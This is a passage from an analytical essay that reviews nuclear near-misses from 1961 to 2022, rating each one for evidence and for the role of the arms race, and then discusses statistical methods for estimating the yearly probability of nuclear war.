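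The same day, an American pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, flew a U-2 spy plane to the North Pole to collect air samples from a recent Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace. Unidentified voices on his radio gave him headings that would have taken him further in, but then he picked up Russian music and turned for Alaska. Soviet fighters followed him for 300 miles before they had to refuel. The Americans sent two fighters to escort him home, which carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of ordinary ones because of the alert. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but Lewis and colleagues cite the historian Michael Dobbs's finding that a pilot alone in his cockpit could fire one by pushing a few buttons.

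Maultsby ran out of fuel and glided clear, and the two sides' fighters never met. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy afterwards that such a plane "could be easily taken for a nuclear bomber". This is one of the best-documented cases because of his letter and a mention of the incident at a White House meeting that morning. It remains uncertain how the Soviet Union would have reacted if the fighters had met, or if its commanders had taken Maultsby's plane for the first aircraft of an attack.

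During the crisis, British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who thought that "mobilisation had sometimes caused war", told his chiefs of staff to do nothing conspicuous. According to official sources, British bombers stayed at 15 minutes' readiness. But the crews all remember sitting in their cockpits for some hours on 27 October, ready to take off within five minutes, and it is still unclear why.

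A few weeks later a false warning arrived by telephone. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for an imminent Soviet attack: two calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The calls came after the Soviet authorities had arrested him. Gervase Cowell, who headed the British intelligence station in Moscow, guessed that Penkovsky had revealed the code and did not alert London, though he was supposed to. The CIA officer who received the same signal passed it on, and his superiors checked further before acting.

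Another story from that weekend has much weaker evidence. In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the recollections of John Bordne, a former airman on the Japanese island of Okinawa. He said that on 28 October crews there received correctly coded orders to launch nuclear cruise missiles. By Bordne's account, Captain William Bassett noticed that the alert level was too low for such an order and that most of the targets were not in the Soviet Union. Bassett therefore refused, Bordne said, and sent armed men to stop a lieutenant who wanted to obey. Bassett had died before the story appeared. Other veterans of the missile units told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that it never happened, and nobody has produced a document showing the order, though a mistaken launch order to several crews should have left a trace. Bordne may be right, but his story depends on one man's memory after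 half a century, so it shouldn't count for as much as B-59, let alone the U-2.

### A bomber over North Carolina

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs leaked fuel and broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, more than 250 times the Hiroshima bomb's. One fell without a working parachute and buried itself in a field, where part of it still lies. The other's parachute opened, and on the way down the bomb went through several of the arming steps it would go through in a real attack.

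In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in a memorandum that the government later declassified. He concluded that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the country and a catastrophe, and he worried that a stray electrical current in the wreck could have bypassed it. The switch prevented an explosion, as intended, but the designers had meant the bomb to have several independent safeguards, and the break-up of the aircraft had disabled or satisfied the others. The evidence is about as strong as any for a near-miss, because engineers had the bombs to examine.

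The bomber was in the air because of the arms race. Strategic Air Command kept some of its bombers flying with live weapons to guard against the surprise attack that the Gaither panel had feared. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and the United States then ended these flights. A small arsenal in guarded bunkers would have been exposed to such accidents far less often, if at all.

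Other accidents resulted from careless handling of weapons. In the early 1960s, NATO handlers unloading a Mark 7 bomb from an aircraft pulled out its arming wires, which started the arming sequence. Lewis and colleagues, who mention such cases but do not analyse them, cite Eric Schlosser's history of the subject for the claim that a fall of a few feet could have set the bomb off if one more component had charged. In August 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear cruise missiles that its crew apparently did not know about.

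### Screens full of missiles

Once the bombers were on the ground again, they needed enough warning of an attack to take off in time. In June 1980, Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that the bombers' alert status had to go up on "any missile warning indication", however unlikely it looked (Brown 1980, *False Missile Alerts*). Ground alert thus reduced the danger of crashes but meant that every false alarm affected the bomber force.

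False alarms were common. Warnings went first to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, which compared satellite sightings of hot rocket exhaust with radar tracks of the missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the conference calls that followed. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four times they went on to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in more senior officers. Nobody had ever called the final kind, a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president.

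The first of the four was on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the west coast picked up a falling piece of an old rocket and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on a call about it at four in the morning. In a memorandum that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) noted that the radar had reported the launch "with high confidence". The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) adds that the experience left him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

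Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a full-scale Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on the way according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war, but without the president aboard. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this warning looked different from earlier false ones because the screens showed the pattern everybody expected of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

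Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and most retellings still say so. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), however, technicians were testing the computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the fault, and its commander did not know whether a person or a machine had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer to run tests on but had not received the money. The radars and satellites detected nothing unusual, and briefers later told Senator Hart that officers had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start. NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

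Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought this reply was insulting. He told colleagues that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

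At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. The duty officer rang NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but he still sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and then the Pentagon's screens showed missiles too. By Brown's account, the command centres recognised the signal as false within two or three minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

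The apparent cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its telephone lines by continuously sending a dummy message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was turning some of those zeros into 2s. NORAD had no display that showed what it was sending, so its officers couldn't see the mistake. The alarm came back on 6 June while technicians were trying to reproduce the fault. Brown later told Carter that the chip had not failed again in further tests.

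The date of the most famous incident from these alarms is uncertain. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recounted the story in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him. In that account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 missiles and then 2,200, and Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dated this to November 1979, but Lewis and colleagues put it on 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at about the hour Gates gives and Odom wrote that he monitored the conference call that night.

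Experts have disagreed about how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June incidents had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. But a witness from Congress's General Accounting Office testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and that fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities had cost more than $16 million. Hart and Goldwater are right about June 1980, when no crisis was under way and the false data were a jumble. But the political scientist Scott Sagan has pointed out that the same fault might have had worse results during a confrontation or a Soviet missile test. The alarm of November 1979 was more worrying in this respect, because the false data on the screens made sense.

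The size of the arsenals also made false alarms more believable. If the Soviet Union had owned only twenty missiles, any officer who saw 1,400 on a screen would have known immediately that it was a computer fault.

### Two scares in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the control centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Relations were already bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering another supervisor's shift, was supposed to pass the warning up at once, because Soviet leaders would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He thought it unlikely that the Americans would start a war with five missiles, and the system could not detect any exhaust trails. He told his superiors it was a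 false alarm. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

Some retellings embellish this account. The Conversation, for instance, says that Petrov never informed his superiors. The details come mostly from interviews he gave about twenty years later, and Lewis and colleagues point out that a more senior officer might have reached the same conclusion. A Soviet general who had worked on nuclear command said that such alarms were frequent, which makes it likelier that Petrov's superiors would have been sceptical. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but we don't know that he was the last person who could have made it.

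From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Soviet intelligence already had an operation, called RYaN, to look for signs of a surprise attack, and feared, among other scenarios, an attack disguised as an exercise. The National Security Archive (2013) found at least four features of Able Archer 83 that earlier exercises had lacked. Lewis and colleagues list several things that Soviet observers could have misread, including a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and radio references to bomber flights as "strikes".

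In response, the Soviet Union wrongly warned its agents in London that American bases had gone on alert, and it raised the readiness of its air forces in Eastern Europe. Leonard Perroots, an American general, learned of the Soviet alert and chose not to respond, according to The Conversation. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). After the State Department released more documents, Kaplan (2021) argued that the two countries had come closer to war than historians had known.

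Other historians think the scare is largely a myth. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, shows that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. General Andrian Danilevich, then on the Soviet General Staff, said nobody there believed in an immediate threat. Both governments also had reasons to misrepresent the danger. The United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe and did not want to frighten the allies who would host them, while the Soviet Union could hope to turn Western opinion against those missiles by seeming alarmed.

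Miles's evidence is strong evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders were about to strike first. It doesn't explain away the air force alert, which was a real precaution by people with real weapons. Moscow has not released the papers of the Politburo or the General Staff, so nobody can say what the leaders thought. It seems clear, though, that Perroots could have made things worse by following normal practice and raising the American alert to match.

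The arms race contributed more to the tension than to the exercise. The Pershing II missiles that NATO was due to deploy on 23 November could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and fear of them was one of the reasons for RYaN.

### After the Cold War

In August 1991 the plotters of a failed coup cut off the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and took the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. They already held the other two briefcases. For about three days Gorbachev had no control over the nuclear arsenal, which the defence minister, one of the plotters, had put on higher alert. The commanders of the nuclear forces later said there had been no danger of losing control, which may be true, but they had an interest in saying so.

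On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It was much larger than their earlier ones, and on Russian radar it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The previous December, Norway had sent Russia a letter, which survives, giving the launch site, dates and predicted landing zone. The letter apparently never reached the radar operators. One Russian concern was that a single missile could be meant to blind the radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack, so seeing only one was less reassuring than it had been to Petrov. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase brought to him and talked to his chief of staff for several minutes, until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia. Accounts of the conversation come from Russian officials and the press, and it is unclear how seriously Yeltsin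 took the threat.

In this case the equipment correctly detected a real rocket, but people misidentified it. By then the United States and Russia had ended their arms race, and relations were better than they had been for decades. But Russia still had a warning system and a decision procedure designed to respond to an American first strike within minutes.

India and Pakistan have also had several crises. In an exercise called Brasstacks in 1986 and 1987, India put 400,000 soldiers within 100 miles of the border without fully informing Pakistan. The two governments used their crisis hotline only after the American ambassador stepped in. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, then fought in Kargil in 1999 and had a long standoff in 2001 and 2002. In May 2025, during four days of strikes on each other's territory, Pakistan's army announced that the prime minister had called a meeting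 of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied that any such meeting had taken place. The announcement and denial look more like signalling than preparation for a launch.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile at Pakistan. It flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani territory and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India said nothing in public for two days, then blamed a technical fault during maintenance, and in August dismissed three officers for not following procedures. The missile carried no warhead, but Pakistani radar operators could not have known that while it was flying. There was only one missile and no crisis in progress, and Pakistan did not fire back. Both governments agree on the launch and the crash site, so there is little doubt about the main facts, though India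 has published little about its inquiry. An accident like this is dangerous between neighbours with nuclear weapons even if their arsenals are small.

In autumn 2022, the fear was that Russia would use a nuclear weapon deliberately. Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, President Putin had said that his nuclear threats were not a bluff, and tens of thousands of his soldiers risked being trapped near Kherson. In November, The New York Times reported that American intelligence had learned of Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a small nuclear weapon. The journalist Bob Woodward wrote in *War* (2024) that at one point American intelligence put the chance of Russia using one at 50 percent. American officials privately warned their Russian counterparts of catastrophic consequences, and in November the head of the CIA met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Turkey.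 Russia withdrew its army from Kherson without a rout.

American officials also said at the time that they had seen no sign of Russia moving nuclear weapons, so whatever the commanders discussed does not seem to have led to preparations. The intelligence is still secret, and Putin's intentions are unknown. The warnings may have stopped him, the orderly retreat may have removed his reason to use a nuclear weapon, or he may have been bluffing all along. It is hard to blame an arms race for this episode, because a government with only a handful of nuclear weapons could have faced the same temptation when its conventional army was losing. Israel apparently did in October 1973, when no other country in the region had the bomb. According to a government aide's later testimony, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused.

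### What the race added

Missiles placed close to the enemy created or worsened the tension in 1962 and 1983, and they left less time to decide how to respond. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, but by the 1960s American systems could give only three to seven minutes' warning of one launched from a submarine off the coast.

Checking a warning can take longer than leaders have to decide. Petrov's leaders had eight to ten minutes, but it took another 15 to 20 before he could be sure that no missiles had arrived, so proof would have come five to twelve minutes too late. Brzezinski estimated that an American president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident about the November 1979 alarm. In both cases, people avoided the problem by trusting their judgment before they had proof.

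High alert makes sense only for a government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. The Air Force designed the Minuteman missile to launch within minutes. The National Security Archive notes that the first full American war plan, approved in 1960, included an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, once American plans included launching while an attack was still on its way. The Soviet Union feared that a strike on Moscow would leave nobody to give orders, so it built Perimeter, a system that let a few officers in a bunker launch the country's missiles if contact with the leadership failed and nuclear explosions had occurred.

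Some technology from the arms race made accidents less likely. Warning satellites let the United States stop flying armed bombers around the clock, and submarines that nobody can find give a government less reason to launch quickly. Small arsenals can carry risks too. Lewis and colleagues observe that a country with few weapons may try to deter a stronger enemy by threatening to use them early, which puts more strain on its command system. With only fifty warheads on each side, there would have been fewer crashes and fewer convincing false alarms of a mass attack, but if those warheads had been easy to destroy, both governments might have been just as quick to react.

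False alarms also complicate the inequality in the first section, which treats $D$, the danger from the builder's own weapon, as fixed. That assumption roughly fits Goldsboro, because a bomb can fall from an American aircraft over North Carolina whatever the rival is doing. But a country would launch missiles at a rival on a false warning only if the rival had missiles to fear. So if building a weapon makes the rival more likely to build one, it increases $D$ as well as $p'$.

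| Case | How far it went | What stopped it | Evidence | Part the race played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | One bomb went through several arming steps | A switch | Strong: recovered bombs | Large: bombers flew armed for fear of a first strike |
| B-59, 1962 | Captain probably called for the nuclear torpedo | Arkhipov, perhaps a blocked stairway | Strong for the chase, fair for the order | Large: missiles in Cuba |
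| Stray U-2, 1962 | Fighters with nuclear missiles took off | The fighters never met | Strong | Large: monitoring of tests, high alert |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Fighters and command aircraft took off | Radars and satellites showed nothing | Strong, but cause never established | Large: a mass attack was believable |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Bomber crews started engines | Officers saw that the data made no sense | Strong | Moderate: bombers had to react to any warning |
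| Petrov, 1983 | Satellite system reported five missiles | Petrov's judgment | Fair: mostly his own account | Large: minutes to decide |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Soviet air forces raised their alert | The exercise ended and Perroots did not respond | Disputed | Large: new missiles in Europe |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Yeltsin opened consultations over his briefcase | The rocket's path became clear | Fair | Inherited: Cold War procedures |
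| Indian missile, 2022 | It landed in Pakistan, unarmed | Pakistan did not fire back | Strong for the launch | Small |
| Ukraine, autumn 2022 | Reported talks among Russian commanders | Unknown | Weak: secret intelligence | Small |

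## What near-misses show about the probability of nuclear war

Premise 4 is that the danger a country adds by building a weapon is smaller than the harm it averts. Testing it requires at least a rough estimate of how likely nuclear weapons are to cause a catastrophe, and near-misses are the obvious evidence. But none of them led to a war, so people can count each one as evidence either that the weapons are dangerous or that the safeguards work. The bomb at Goldsboro, for example, nearly exploded, but a safety switch worked.

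### Danger, or safeguards that work?

Engineers learn from near-misses by looking at how far each failure progressed towards an accident. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* gives the example of Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris and burst, rupturing a fuel tank, and the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who had studied those failures could have seen the danger before the crash.

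The probability of nuclear war is harder to estimate than that of an aircraft accident. Tyres burst often enough for engineers to measure the rate, and they could use data from other aircraft to estimate how often leaking fuel catches fire. Nobody has comparable data on how often a president who receives a convincing false warning orders a launch.

Scott Sagan's 1993 book The Limits of Safety used American near-misses to compare two theories of accidents. High-reliability theorists think an organisation can run a hazardous technology with almost no serious accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups, trust trained people on the spot and learn from mistakes. Normal-accident theorists, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, think serious accidents will eventually happen in a system whose parts affect each other quickly and in ways nobody foresaw, and that backups can make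 things worse by adding more parts. Sagan found more dangerous incidents than high-reliability theory predicts, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

Two incidents in Greenland show what he meant about backups. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes how Strategic Air Command lost contact with its warning radar at Thule in November 1961, found that its line to NORAD was also dead, and told its alert crews to prepare for take-off. The telephone company was supposed to have built separate circuits, but both ran through one switch in Colorado, which had failed. A bomber over Greenland ended the alarm by contacting the radar station. But in January 1968, a B-52 on the same kind of watch crashed near Thule while carrying hydrogen bombs. If one had exploded, commanders might well have thought the Soviet Union had destroyed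 the radar.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist, emphasises luck. In their Chatham House report on near-misses, he, Lewis and their colleagues argue that deterrence is not the only plausible explanation for the absence of nuclear war, because individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions. Gervase Cowell, for example, was supposed to pass on Penkovsky's signal and didn't. The procedure deserves no credit for that, but it was not pure chance either, since governments choose and train the people in these posts. If most officers would have done what Cowell did, their judgment is a fairly dependable safeguard, even though it is not part of the written procedure.

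Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, disagrees that luck explains the record. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that leaders were, with rare exceptions, careful and responsible, and that even the worst incidents did not come very close to nuclear war. He is clearly right about some of them. In 1968, American commanders studied nuclear options for defending the base at Khe Sanh in Vietnam, but the secretary of defense told the president it was inconceivable that anyone would recommend using nuclear weapons there. Prudence is a much weaker explanation for Goldsboro, or for the stray U-2 incident, in which the Soviet and American fighters never met.

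Evidence could settle some of this disagreement. One question is how many safeguards were still working when an incident ended. In June 1980 the radars, the satellites and the officers' own scepticism were all still available, whereas at Goldsboro only a single switch was left. Another question is whether someone else in the same position would have made the same decision. Researchers could give many officers the same false warning and count how many passed it on. War games already provide something similar, and Hellman mentions one that an American general described in 2018 as ending "with global nuclear war". The results of most war games are secret.

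It would also help to know whether organisations learn from such mistakes. On 28 October 1962 radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida, because a satellite had appeared while they were running a test tape of an attack. In November 1979 test software got into NORAD's live displays. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to the whole state, which the agency took 38 minutes to withdraw. Three confusions between a test and an attack in 56 years suggest that organisations learn poorly, although these were different organisations and the Hawaiian one had no weapons.

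The Florida case also suggests that safeguards can weaken in a crisis. The operators did not know about the satellite because the facility that should have told them had been given other work during the Cuban crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not running. If crises weaken safeguards in this way, a good record in calm years is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What 77 years without a war rule out

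The simplest estimate ignores near-misses altogether. At least two rival countries have had nuclear weapons since August 1949, and in those 77 years nobody has used one in war. If the chance of a nuclear war is the same number $p$ every year, the chance of getting through 77 years is $(1-p)^{77}$. Setting this at one in twenty gives the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95 percent standard:

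$$(1-p)^{77} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3.8\%$$

Seventy-seven years without nuclear war rules out very few estimates of the yearly risk. The world had a 46 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long if the yearly risk was 1 percent, and a 93 percent chance if it was 0.1 percent. The record is about twice as likely under the lower figure, so someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should now favour the lower by only about two to one.

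Whether the yearly risk of nuclear war is 1 percent or 0.1 percent matters a great deal over a century. The chance of at least one war in that time is $1-(1-p)^{100}$, where $p$ is the yearly risk. This is 63 percent at the higher risk and about 10 percent at the lower.

These calculations rest on assumptions that are all doubtful:

- **The risk is constant.** Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. If so, the 3.8 percent limit applies to the average over the whole period, and the risk today could be well above or below it.
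- **The future resembles the past.** Scouras, who has written on how to assess nuclear risk, considers projections of a decade or more inherently suspect because the world changes too fast. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and then shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance that a war ever happens is only about 18 percent.
- **Each year is independent of the last.** A scare can make the following years safer, as when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after 1962, or it can leave both sides more hostile.
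- **Somebody knows the rate.** If 0.1 and 1 percent are equally likely, the chance of a war within a century is about 36 percent, the average of the two results. Using the average rate, 0.55 percent, gives 42 percent, which is too high.

In the calculations, a single battlefield explosion and a war with thousands of warheads also count as the same event. The years are not equivalent trials either, because there were two nuclear powers in 1950 and later there were nine.

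### Wars that leave nobody to count them

In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that using survival as evidence has a deeper problem, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. Anyone looking back at history will therefore find no such catastrophe, however likely it was. They called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow". Baum and colleagues cite this selection effect as a reason to think the risk of nuclear war is higher than the historical record suggests.

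The size of the effect depends on how deadly the war would be. Let $P$ be the chance of a war during the period and $q$ the chance that a war, if it happened, would leave nobody to ask the question. Among the possible histories that still contain someone to ask, the share with no war is

$$\frac{1-P}{1-qP}$$

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance $P$ of a nuclear war over 77 years is 54 percent. If a war would always leave survivors ($q=0$), the formula gives the ordinary 46 percent chance of no war. If a war would certainly kill everyone ($q=1$), it gives 100 percent whatever the yearly risk, so survival would be no evidence about that risk. If $q$ is 10 percent, the formula gives 49 percent, and a record without nuclear war is still 1.9 times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent. The correction is therefore small unless a nuclear war would probably kill everyone.

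Even for a war that would kill everyone, the correction isn't obviously right. A patient who wakes up after an operation could not have observed his own death, but waking up is still some evidence that the operation was safe. Similarly, someone in 1949 could have written down a high and a low estimate of the risk and noted that people were more likely to be around to read them in 2026 if the low one was right. Defenders of the anthropic shadow take the survival of observers as given before they weigh the evidence. The objection is that survival was itself in doubt, so it should count as evidence. The patient example makes this objection look stronger to most people, but philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence in general.

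Whoever is right about that, the effect can't hide small events, because a single nuclear bomb used on a battlefield would have left almost everyone alive to observe it. The fact that this hasn't happened since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence that leaders rarely choose to use even one nuclear weapon, though it doesn't show how far a war would escalate if one of them did.

### Why counting incidents adds so little

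Baum and colleagues sorted the ways a nuclear war could begin into 14 scenarios and compiled 60 related incidents from 1945 to 2018. They gave no overall probability, because experts disagree about how close each incident came to nuclear war. The list includes the Second World War, in which the United States used nuclear weapons, so 59 of the 60 incidents did not lead to nuclear war.

There is a standard way of turning a run of harmless trials into a probability. If every possible risk from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand (statisticians call this a uniform prior), then after $n$ incidents without a war the estimated chance that the next one leads to war is

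$$\frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{61} \approx 1.6\%$$

The list covers about 72 years after 1945, or 0.82 incidents a year, so this suggests a risk of about 1.3 percent a year.

That estimate uses near-misses but hardly depends on how many there were. If historians found ten times as many harmless incidents, the risk per incident would fall to 0.17 percent, the number per year would rise to 8.2, and the yearly risk would be 1.4 percent. Each harmless incident adds an opportunity for war but also makes the average incident look less dangerous, and the two effects nearly cancel. As in the simpler calculation, the number of years without a war mostly determines the answer.

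The other assumptions are also weak. The uniform prior implies that, before seeing any evidence, one should expect half of all such incidents to end in nuclear war. That is implausible for incidents like the one in October 1962, when a bear set off an intruder alarm at one American base and a wiring fault at another turned it into a launch alarm. Another common prior, which puts more weight on very low and very high risks, halves the estimate to 0.8 percent per incident. The incidents are also not independent, since five of them come from the Cuban crisis. Nor are they alike. They include an attempt by Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist, and the Okinawa launch order, which may never have happened.

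What would help is a judgment of how dangerous each incident was. Graves, a statistician, proposes estimating the chance that an essentially identical repetition would lead to war. When someone called this "rank speculation", he replied that refusing to speculate amounts in practice to treating the chance as negligible. If $q_i$ is the chance for incident $i$ and $T$ is the number of years, the yearly risk is roughly

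$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i q_i$$

In an invented example, the worst of the 59 incidents has a one-in-ten chance of causing war, four others have a 1 percent chance each, and the remaining 54 have a 0.1 percent chance each. These chances add up to 0.194, or 0.27 percent a year, and the worst incident accounts for just over half of the total. Raising its chance to one in three more than doubles the yearly risk, to 0.59 percent. A few judgments about 1962 can therefore affect the estimate more than decades of research on minor false alarms.

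### How dangerous was October 1962?

The people who managed the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how likely it was to lead to war. President Kennedy put the odds "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) also cites two of Kennedy's advisers. McGeorge Bundy put the risk at one in 100, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said they hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange.

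Even odds of a war in 1962, spread over 77 years, are equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.9 percent a year, before counting any other incident. Odds of one in three give 0.5 percent a year, and Bundy's figure gives 0.013 percent, about seventy times less than the risk from even odds. These estimates may not all be for the same event, since Kennedy gave odds of war and Dillon was talking about a nuclear exchange.

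None of them had all the facts. The Soviet Union had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba to repel an invasion, and Kennedy's advisers did not know about them. Early in the crisis, Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and someone drafted a speech for him announcing that the strikes had taken place. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said that the invaders "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire". This is a good reason to put the risk above Bundy's figure, but it doesn't establish Kennedy's figure, because he turned against an attack even without knowing about the weapons.

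Hellman's estimate for the B-59 submarine shows how rough such judgments are. He suggests it had around a 25 percent chance of firing its nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to fire it. But people remember these two officers because they disagreed, and witnesses give conflicting accounts of whether the captain was ordering an attack or a dive. Even if the submarine had fired, one torpedo at sea might not have led to a general war.

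### Chains of events

A more systematic method is to divide the road to war into steps and estimate each one separately. In 2008 Hellman did this for a crisis like the Cuban one. Baum and colleagues write his model as

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{start}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3$$

where $\lambda$ is the yearly rate of full-scale war between the United States and Russia, $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ the rate of events that could set off a crisis, $P_1$ the chance that such an event becomes a crisis, $P_2$ the chance that a crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon, and $P_3$ the chance that this leads to full-scale war. He took the first two from history, at 6 percent a year and one in three. History has nothing to offer on the last two, so he let each range from 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying everything gives between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. Hellman calls this range a lower bound,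 since it covers only one route to war.

The historical inputs are weak because Hellman had only three starting events: the Cuban crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and a plan for American missile defences in Eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 18 percent a year for the true rate, and one crisis among three events is almost no evidence about $P_1$.

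*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models false alarms as a similar chain of successive conference calls about a warning, followed by the president's decision whether to launch. Hart and Goldwater's figures imply 98 calls a year to evaluate possible threats. Four calls in all, or 2.7 percent, went up to the next level. None of the four reached the president, but with so few cases, the chance that such a call would reach him could still be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. There are no data on whether a president would then launch.

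The chain also changes in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* to the paper reports that when tensions are high, a positive signal from a single type of sensor would be enough for American officers to call a warning highly reliable, and that losing a sensor to apparent hostile action would count as such a signal. Under those rules, the 1961 telephone switch failure would have looked a lot like an attack.

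With so many unknowns, the estimated ranges are extremely wide. Simon Beard, who studies extinction risks at Cambridge, reports that Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a war between the United States and Russia at 0.001 to 7 percent a year, a 7,000-fold difference. Beard concludes from this and three other estimates that the chance of a nuclear war starting is probably around 0.1 percent a year and could be considerably higher. His figure is reasonable but not much more than a guess, since it averages estimates of different events.

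In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) looked back over 66 years and considered three routes to nuclear war: a crisis, an accident or misperception, and an escalating conventional war. He concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over that period had been more than 50 percent, or just over 1 percent a year at a constant rate.

By 2020 Hellman preferred a much simpler argument. A yearly risk of 10 percent is almost surely too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. That leaves about 1 percent, or roughly 0.3 to 3 percent. The case against 10 percent is sound, but the case against 0.1 percent rests on an intuition that a thousand years is too long. Hellman says that most of the roughly 1,000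 people he informally asked share this intuition, but the record fits 0.1 percent slightly better than 1 percent.

### Asking experts and forecasters

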